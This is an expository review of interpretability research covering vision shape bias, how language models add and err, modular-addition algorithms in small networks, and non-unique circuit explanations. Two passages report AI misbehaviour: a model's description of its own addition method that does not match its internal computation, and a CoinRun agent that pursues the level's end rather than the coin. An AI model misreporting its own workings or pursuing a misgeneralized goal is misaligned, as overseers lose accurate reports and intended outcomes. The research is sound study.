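Tests with shuffled tiles and white contours do not show whether a network takes in how the parts of an object are arranged. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this by using an image generator to produce sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a network cannot tell them apart by tallying what the tiles contain.

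The test has 72 such pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network scores only if it identifies both pictures in a pair. Guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right. ResNet-50 got 17% of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures with text, got 78%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The best models approached human performance. Networks that process only small squares got between 1% and 6%, which makes it unlikely that the others succeeded by using details where tiles meet.

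Across 86 models, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias. Training on painted pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias sharply but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Doshi and colleagues also erased the texture from the background of cue-conflict images without changing the objects. This alone raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on painted pictures had, which supports Burgert and colleagues' objection about the background and means that a network's measured shape bias depends partly on how the test images were made.

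### What survives of the original finding

People and networks classified the same cue-conflict images, so flaws in the images cannot by themselves explain why people named the shape and networks the texture. The faintness of the textures may explain some of the human preference for shape, but probably not all of it. Kim and colleagues found that people recognised the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. If recognising one cue does not affect recognising the other, people who named whichever cue they recognised, and chose at random when they recognised both, would have a shape bias of about 71%, well below the observed 95.9%. The silhouette icons may also have encouraged people to choose the shape, but people in the suppression test had only words to choose from and still did almost as well without the texture.

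The objection about the background can also support the claim that networks go by texture. People saw the same textured backgrounds and were not swayed by them. A network that adds up local evidence from the whole picture, regardless of where the object ends, is doing much of what researchers mean by going by texture. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette. They found that the networks' bias towards texture was weaker, but considered the results largely in line with the main experiment.

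The finding that these networks prefer texture therefore holds up, though the strength of the preference depends on the pictures. The paper also concludes more broadly that "machine recognition today overly relies on object textures", but the cue-conflict test could not establish this because it measures preference, not reliance.

The critics have not agreed on a replacement. Burgert and colleagues find more reliance on shape, Jiang and colleagues more on texture, and Kim and colleagues roughly equal ability with both. Kim and colleagues cite the suppression results as support, but also report that Burgert and colleagues' test does not detect the expected effect of training meant to strengthen the use of shape. They also disagree with Doshi and colleagues about that training, which adds painted pictures to the training set. It raised ResNet-50's score on white contours from 0.56 to 0.73 but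 hardly helped networks with anagrams.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "shape". A network can do well on a contour test by recognising a curved handle, but an anagram also requires it to register where the handle is relative to everything else. The standard ResNet-50 tolerates a coarse shuffle fairly well, fails under a fine one and does badly on anagrams. This suggests that it relies mostly on structures larger than the grain of a surface but smaller than a whole object. Burgert and colleagues call such structures local shape. Geirhos and colleagues, whose textures included crowds of bottles, would count many of them as texture. Their claim that these networks make little use of global shape has held up better than their use of the word "texture" for what the networks rely on instead.

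### Evidence from inside the networks

A network can favour texture and still retain information about shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that probes could read the shape category from AlexNet's activations with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, even though AlexNet's answers favour texture. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. The networks' last layers seemed to remove some of the shape information.

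These numbers are weak evidence about strategy, because probes can also detect shape and texture in untrained networks, which have no strategy for recognising objects. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both shape and texture with over 60% accuracy on one set of pictures, where guessing would give 4.3%.

Doshi and colleagues also intervened in the computation of DINOv2, a transformer that got 61% of the anagram pairs right. They restricted its attention, which lets patches of a picture exchange information, in one layer at a time. The anagram score collapsed when patches in the middle layers could draw only on neighbours one or two patches away, but hardly changed when they could draw only on patches farther away. This is causal evidence that the model solves anagrams by combining distant parts of the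 picture.

ResNet-50 has no attention to restrict, so the researchers compared its activations. At every layer, two pictures made of the same tiles had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made of different tiles. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, one of the best models on the anagrams, the pictures of the same animal had the more similar activations. Like ResNet-50's behaviour, these results suggest that ResNet-50 makes little use of how parts are arranged. They do not show whether the local features it does use are better described as texture or as shape.

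## What wrong sums reveal about how language models add

Arithmetic suits the study of errors because every problem has one right answer, so researchers can compare a wrong answer with it digit by digit. If the correct sum is 833, an answer of 823 suggests a different fault from an answer of 834. Researchers have used patterns in these errors to form hypotheses about how language models add, and in several cases have then looked for the same patterns in the models' activations.

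### Errors that are close in digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, 5,000 addition problems, each with seven numbers and a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across problems with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, and often not the last one.

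This is hard to explain if the model represents a number as a quantity, like a position on a ruler. Noise in that position would usually produce an answer just above or below the right one, so 833 would come out as 831 or 834 more often than as 633. A second test, in which the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, also suggests that it doesn't represent numbers this way. On a ruler, 121 and 171 are easier to tell apart than 121 and 122, but a bigger gap didn't reliably help the model. It was wrong on 8% of the pairs that differed in the hundreds digit, 3% in the tens and 6% in the units.

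Levy and Geva therefore suspected that the model represents each digit separately. That would be surprising, because Llama 3 receives any number below 1,000 as a single token, and nothing in the token itself shows that 375 consists of a 3, a 7 and a 5. They trained probes to read each digit as a point on a circle, like a clock face with ten hours. The digit t is at (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), which puts 9 next to 0. On numbers not used in training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral 7B, which receives each digit as its own token. A circular probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Probes for the digits in other bases mostly succeeded less than 20% of the time.

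The next experiment tested whether Llama uses this code. Given "375 + 0 =", it normally answers 375. Moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle adds 5 to that digit and drops any carry, so 7 becomes 2 and the answer should change to 325. The intervention produced the exact intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A comparable intervention on the value as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circular code evidently influences the answer, but because the intervention usually missed the exact number, the code is probably not the only way the model represents numbers.

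The errors suggested that the model represents a number as separate digits. They were not evidence that it represents each digit as a point on a circle, because a model that stored a plain list of digits could have made the same mistakes.

### Slipped columns and missed carries

Longer sums give models more chances to make characteristic mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. They used 100 problems at each length. All six models that worked without tools became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better, because it usually calculated the sum with a short program.

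Most of the errors matched one of two faults in school addition, the method of writing one number under the other and adding the columns from right to left. The first is misalignment. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number slips one column to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten columns. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

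The second fault is a close-carry error, which occurs when a column adds up to 9, just too little to carry, or 10, just enough. In 52 + 38 = 90, the right-hand column adds up to 10, and a model that misses the carry begins its answer with 8 instead of 9. In 52 + 37 = 89, that column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway begins with 9 instead of 8. The researchers judged each answer by its leftmost wrong digit, because language models write numbers from left to right.

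These two faults accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude's were mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly misalignments. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and occasionally thousands of digits long.

Neither fault shows that the models use school addition, even though both are easy to describe in its terms. A model that adds in some other way might also have trouble with columns that sum to 9 or 10.

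GPT-5's accuracy was also higher when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any one or two remaining digits in a shorter token at the end. For example, 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. GPT-5 therefore made more mistakes when the numbers ended in a short token.

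The misalignments of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit pattern, most often slipping by three columns, the width of a full token. GPT-4o has the same kind of tokenizer, and Bie and colleagues inferred from token counts that Claude does too. The Gemini models and Google's smaller Gemma 3, which appear to receive one digit per token, showed no three-digit pattern and most often slipped by one column. This match between token width and error pattern is good evidence that tokenization affects how models line numbers up, and finding it required no access to their activations. But short tokens cannot be the whole cause, because the models with one digit per token made more misalignment errors overall.

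Close-carry errors looked more like chance. Suppose a model fails on each close carry with probability p, whatever happened on the others. It then gets through a problem with n close carries with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 2%, a model would get through fifteen close carries without a mistake 74% of the time, and thirty 55% of the time. Bie and colleagues tested this on problems with exactly fifteen close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They excluded answers with other kinds of error, chose p to match each model's error rate, and compared the position of the first mistake with the formula's prediction. The match was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models failed less often than predicted on the last close carry.

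All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones calculate better. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, gave models seven multiplications five times each. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, a major improvement on the results of May 2025. But *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists the addition of large integers among the tasks that frontier models still get wrong. Both findings could be true, since the check used numbers of at most nine digits and most of Bie and colleagues' problems were far longer.

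### The carry as a noisy estimate

A person adding on paper starts from the right and knows each carry before needing it. A language model that writes its answer from left to right has to work out the carry into each column before writing any of the digits to the right. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

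In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Wen and colleagues call this figure the carry potential. The true carry is its whole part, 1, which makes the hundreds digit 6 and the total 651.

In their noisy quantization model, the network's estimate of the carry potential includes some random noise. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of the carry potential, the probability of an error is

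Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that come out too small and the second those that come out too large. Changing one digit of the example shows how sharply the risk varies when σ is 0.05:

| Sum | Carry potential | Correct hundreds digit | Predicted risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 392 + 136 = 651 | 1.51 | 6 | almost 0% |
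| 123 + 392 + 176 = 691 | 1.91 | 6 | 4% |
| 123 + 392 + 186 = 701 | 2.01 | 7 | 42% |

The predicted error rate is high when the carry potential is near a whole number and close to zero in between. Wen and colleagues compared this curve with the errors of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For digits that were off by one, which made up 93% of the errors at the position they studied most closely, the curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate, with the noise, σ, at about 0.05. The noise grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. Two other small models produced similar curves. The first and last columns of the sums did not follow the pattern.

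The curve also explains why close carries are error-prone. When two numbers are added and the column to the right comes to 9, counting any carry into it, the carry potential lies between 0.9 and 1. When that column comes to 10, the potential lies between 1 and 1.1. Bie and colleagues' close carries are therefore exactly the cases within 0.1 of the threshold, so the two groups found the same weak point in different models. But the formula (1 − p)ⁿ gives every close carry the same risk of error, while the noise model predicts different risks. With σ at 0.05, the risk is 42% at a potential of 0.99 and only 4% at 0.91. Sorting the larger models' close-carry errors by the next column to the right would show whether they follow the curve too.

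An answer digit that is one too high could come from a wrong carry or from a column added wrongly, and the error alone doesn't show which. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the column's own sum from the model's final layer and another to read the carry potential, then recalculated each answer digit from the two readings. The recalculated digits were correct 86.7% of the time, about as often as the model's own (86.3%). Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the column reading with the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Carrying was therefore the weaker part of the model's addition, at least in what the probes could read.

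The researchers also tried to change answers by shifting the final activations along a line from the typical state for "4, with a carry of 1" towards the typical state for "5, with a carry of 2". In their examples, answers near the threshold changed after a smaller push than answers far from it. This evidence is limited because the line connects two answers as well as two carries, so a push along it could change the digit without acting on any estimate of the carry. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that performs the addition.

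Wen and colleagues also found 0 and 9 far apart in Qwen's final layer, whereas the two digits are neighbors on Levy and Geva's circle. These findings need not conflict, because Levy and Geva probed numbers that the model had just received, while Wen and colleagues studied the digit it was about to write.

### Where the carry model fails

Multiplication also involves carries, so it can test how far the noise model extends. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the best version of the bathtub curve fitted the errors worse than a flat line. One possible reason is that carries in multiplication are much larger. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81 = 162, and the 8 carried from the units brings it to 170, so 17 carries into the next column. The model must also compute several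 partial products before adding them, and any of these can be wrong.

The errors had a different pattern, which is not what we would expect from carries. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the right digit (both odd or both even). Chance would produce 44.4%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, for example, the model would be much more likely to write 1,672 than 1,682.

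Parity and the remainder after division by 5 together determine a digit, so this pattern would arise if the model tracked parity more reliably than the remainder. Bolton and colleagues suggest something similar but have not yet tested it by examining the model's activations, as Levy and Geva did with probes.

It also cannot be a general account of how language models multiply, because a Llama and a Gemma model were at chance. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker version of the effect, at 69.5% and 67.9%. One of these, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was more accurate overall than Qwen3.5-2B (60.8% compared with 56.4%), so the more accurate of the two did not have the stronger effect. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one, so noisy carries may still contribute to errors there.

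Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a rival explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, rather than on carries. Only a few tokens matter at each step of a sum, but the model gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors build up over a long problem, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold.

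Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For a problem of length c with q = 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this with independent errors that are equally likely at every digit. I set both formulas to give the same accuracy at 50 digits.

| Length | Independent slips | Accumulating errors |
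|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 50 digits | 63% | 63% |
| 100 digits | 40% | 22% |

Independent slips lower accuracy even on short problems, whereas accumulating errors have almost no effect until the problem is fairly long. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent slips fits their data poorly. This does not contradict Bie and colleagues, who applied the formula only to close carries, after excluding misaligned answers, in which one slip can make every digit wrong.

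The accumulation formula fitted most results from about 200,000 prompts across three models and eight tasks, including reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It fitted ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that this model used different methods at different lengths. When they told it to use a single digit-by-digit method, its accuracy followed the formula. This supports their suspicion, but the new prompt also made the model write out intermediate steps, which changes the task in other ways.

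The formula's good fit to accuracy is limited evidence for what causes the errors. Raju and Netrapalli did not measure attention inside any of the models, and a version of the formula in which errors build up more slowly fit about as well. Accuracy scores also don't distinguish a slipped column from a missed carry, so they leave out the information that was most useful to Bie and colleagues.

A more direct test used a prompt that labeled each digit with its place in the number, which should make the right digits easier to attend to. With the labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The account predicts this improvement, but the labels would help any model that tends to misalign columns, whatever the cause.

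### Many partial rules

Errors had shown that sums go wrong in single digits, at carries near a threshold and at the edges of tokens, but they had revealed much less about how models get sums right. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and Xu (2025) studied this through models' behaviour, changing problems in ways that should make no difference to a system that applies the rules of addition. When they replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, accuracy fell to 7.5% or less. Models gave different answers to a + b and b + a in up to 20% of cases. Stating the rules in the prompt made performance worse. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying rules.

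The results are suggestive, but a system that followed the rules and sometimes slipped could produce the second result. If it got each version of a problem right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get both right 81% of the time and could give two different answers in up to 19% of cases. The result of the test with symbols is harder to explain by random slips, though unfamiliar notation makes a problem harder even for someone who knows the rules.

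In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four open models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, for the method they use to solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number and the answer are single tokens. They used activation patching to identify the parts of the model that contribute to the answer. A few attention components copy information about the numbers and the operation to the final position, and later layers then raise the score of the correct answer. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right, and the model needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers.

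Most of those neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the answers in that range. Such weak rules can together produce an exact answer. If a second neuron favours results between 140 and 160 and a third favours results ending in 8, each of the three also raises the scores of many wrong answers, but only 158 is raised by all of them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which differs from both the school method and a memorised table of sums.

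They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero because the remaining rules still favoured the correct answer.

The researchers then compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had expected that too few might. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on these problems. A list of wrong answers could not have shown this, because a missing rule and a weak one may lead to the same mistake.

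There is strong evidence that these neurons matter, but it is less certain that the researchers' categories describe them fully. Nikankin and colleagues themselves defined the kinds of rule after looking at the neurons' activity, and counted a neuron as following a rule when the match passed a chosen threshold. They also studied answers that the model produces in a single step. Long sums like those in *AI-rithmetic* require a new step for every token of the answer, and a model may handle those differently.

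Their account is compatible with Levy and Geva's, although the two groups described the same model, Llama 3 8B, in different terms. A circular code represents the digits of a number, and a rule such as "the result ends in 8" could use that representation.

### Claude's description of its own method

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They identified features, patterns of activity that they could match to a meaning, and followed their influence from the question to the answer. The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ends in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

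The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum. In one academic citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the publication year had to be 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the original feature to add a 6 and a 9.

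When someone asked the model how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 again in this conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Its reply correctly describes how people add, but is poor evidence of how the model does. The comparison doesn't prove that the model never carries, because it covers only one sum and tracing recovers only part of what happens in a network.

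Errors might not have exposed the mismatch. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. The two-path method can easily produce the same answer, because if its estimate is just below 90 instead of 92, the nearest number that ends in 5 is 85.

A better test is a sum such as 32 + 53, which requires no carrying. The two-path method could still miss by ten and give 75 or 95, but a forgotten carry could not cause either error. Repeated errors of this kind would count against the model's own description of how it adds. But the test works only on a model that sometimes gets these sums wrong, because correct answers fit both methods equally well.

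## Two networks that add without error

When two networks make no mistakes, their confusion matrices have only zeros off the diagonal and the error consistency between them is undefined. Researchers have studied this situation most closely in modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2.

With a modulus of 59, the task also has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can ask them all. Two networks that get every question right have the same decision rule, so a researcher can't distinguish them by their answers. But a network chooses each answer by giving every possible answer a score, called a logit, and picking the one with the highest score. These scores can differ between two networks even when their chosen answers are the same.

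### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. At first it fitted only those sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

The researchers worked out from the weights and activations that the network was turning numbers into angles. It places a number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using identities such as

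cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

and gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Passing the modulus needs no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

With only one frequency, the right answer would barely outscore the next best. For k = 1 and a modulus of 113, the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998. The network widened this margin by using five frequencies and adding their scores. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so the right answer always scores highest, but the answers that score next highest vary.

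A weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The removals are stronger evidence than the close fit because they show that the network depends on these five frequencies and does not need the rest.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock algorithm. It requires the network to multiply sines and cosines, which attention makes possible. The researchers trained two transformers on sums modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed, uniform attention. Both reached perfect accuracy, but the one with uniform attention seemed to use a different method, which the researchers named the pizza algorithm.

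This method adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The point halfway between a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The lines cut the disc into slices, hence the name. To get from half the angle to the whole one, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, since its ordinary layers easily compute absolute values. The two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

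clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are neighbours on the circle, the midpoint is near the edge and its direction is clear. If they are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre, where the slices are narrow.

A modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1 are enough to show the effect. The four sums in the table all equal 5, and the closest competing answers are always 4 and 6.

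| Sum | Steps apart on the circle | Clock: score of 5 | Clock: score of 4 and 6 | Pizza: score of 5 | Pizza: score of 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 1 + 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both algorithms answer 5 every time. The clock's margin over the next-best answer is always 0.38, while the pizza's margin shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08 as the two numbers move apart. The pizza's margin never reaches zero because, with an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other.

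### Reading the algorithm from the scores

Zhong and colleagues measured this with a quantity called distance irrelevance. They calculated how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged this over all differences, and divided it by the variation among all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference completely determines the score and close to 1 if it has almost no influence. It was 0.17 for the network with uniform attention and 0.85 for the other.

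A low value is good evidence for the pizza. A high value is evidence against it, but is less informative about what the network does instead. The value is undefined for a perfect clock, because its right answers all score 1 and the calculation becomes 0/0. The ordinary network's 0.85 therefore reflects variation that the clock formula does not predict.

Checking how well a single formula fits could also mislead investigators. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated the scores of an artificial, perfect pizza and found that the clock's formula explained 81% of their variation. The extra factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the clock's share is (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 0.81. Someone who had not thought of the pizza could easily mistake such a network for a noisy clock. By the same calculation, the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is too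 high for a pure pizza.

Damaging the networks can make their errors differ as well as their scores. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b. When the clock network was damaged in the same way, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. As with mergesort and quicksort stopped early, the errors distinguish methods that give the same finished answers. But this test requires access to the network's internals, while distance irrelevance requires only its scores.

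### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and several other networks all carry out one abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number on both lists is 10.

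A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so the networks use a looser method. The neurons for one frequency respond to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer is the number with the most total support across the groups. The rules of thumb inside Llama 3 8B combine in much the same way. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, as their theory predicted.

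Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published. For each network, they took the first-layer neurons tuned to one frequency and mapped their activity over all pairs of numbers. Both maps were discs, the shape expected from the pizza algorithm, and in both networks the neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

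This is strong evidence that the two networks are more alike inside than Zhong and colleagues believed, but their outputs still differ. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, distance irrelevance did not always separate the two kinds of attention, and neither did a second measure from Zhong and colleagues, which compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input. Yet the difference between the two kinds on that second measure is "very strong" by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own statistics, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the two are very close on every measure.

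They also found that a design that keeps the two inputs separate tends to have high distance irrelevance, even though its activity forms a doughnut-shaped surface rather than the clock's circle. Sager and colleagues' networks also received the inputs separately and scored above 0.97 on distance irrelevance. Those scores rule out the pizza, but they don't show that the networks multiply sines and cosines as the clock does.

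Whether two networks use the same strategy therefore depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. Mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms, but both are "divide and conquer" methods. The clock and the pizza share a decision rule and perhaps an abstract algorithm, but they compute their scores with different formulas.

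The right level of detail depends on the prediction. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums it will get wrong after losing a circle requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza. Other predictions require still finer detail. Sager and colleagues trained networks that passed their checks for the same algorithm and had similar accuracy, but some effectively used 154 neurons and others 254. The more concentrated networks tolerated random neuron deletion less well but learned subtraction about twice as fast.

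### Several explanations for one network

Even at a fixed level of description, examining a network's internals may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

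The researchers first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that could do the task alone. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to match each circuit's neurons to logical steps. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activity, when changed, had exactly the effects that each algorithm predicted. This causal test, similar to activation patching, is stricter, but it still produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

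As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. Even if a circuit can do the task alone, the intact network may not rely on it, or may rely on several circuits together. Suppose a network computes its answer along two separate routes and adds the results. Either route alone gives the right answer, so a search finds two perfect circuits, and preferring the smaller one doesn't help if they are the same size. Disrupting each route while leaving the other intact would lower the right answer's score both times, showing that the network uses both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends more targeted interventions of this kind. It also recommends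 running the same analysis on networks with random weights, because several methods find plausible explanations there too.

Language models also have interchangeable parts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Patching 12 neurons with their activity from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might wrongly describe it as the place where the model stores the intermediate step.

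In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show the opposite mistake of inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with copying the others, and in the four larger models a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules, so the failure to find separate mechanisms in the language models is not just due to insensitive tests.

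Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for someone who only wants to predict and control a network. That is reasonable as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions in the situations that matter. If they predict different effects for some intervention, researchers can test that intervention and discard the explanations that fail, just as they would use a diagnostic trial to choose between strategies.

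## Two game agents that pursue the wrong target

An agent in a video game makes hundreds of moves, whereas a network that adds two numbers only gives an answer, and where the agent ends up can show what it was heading for. Two agents are the usual examples of goal misgeneralization because both play competently but still miss the reward. One plays a platform game called CoinRun, and the other is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Researchers have studied the internal workings of both.

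### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, an agent moves from left to right past pits, saws and moving enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. A program generates each level, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. But the coin in the standard game is always at the far right, so an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads for the right-hand end.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and tested it on new ones in which the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, unless it ran into the coin by chance.

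The researchers counted a failed run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as a failure of its objective if it reached the end without the coin. The 2022 version of the paper, by Langosco and colleagues, calls the second kind goal misgeneralization.

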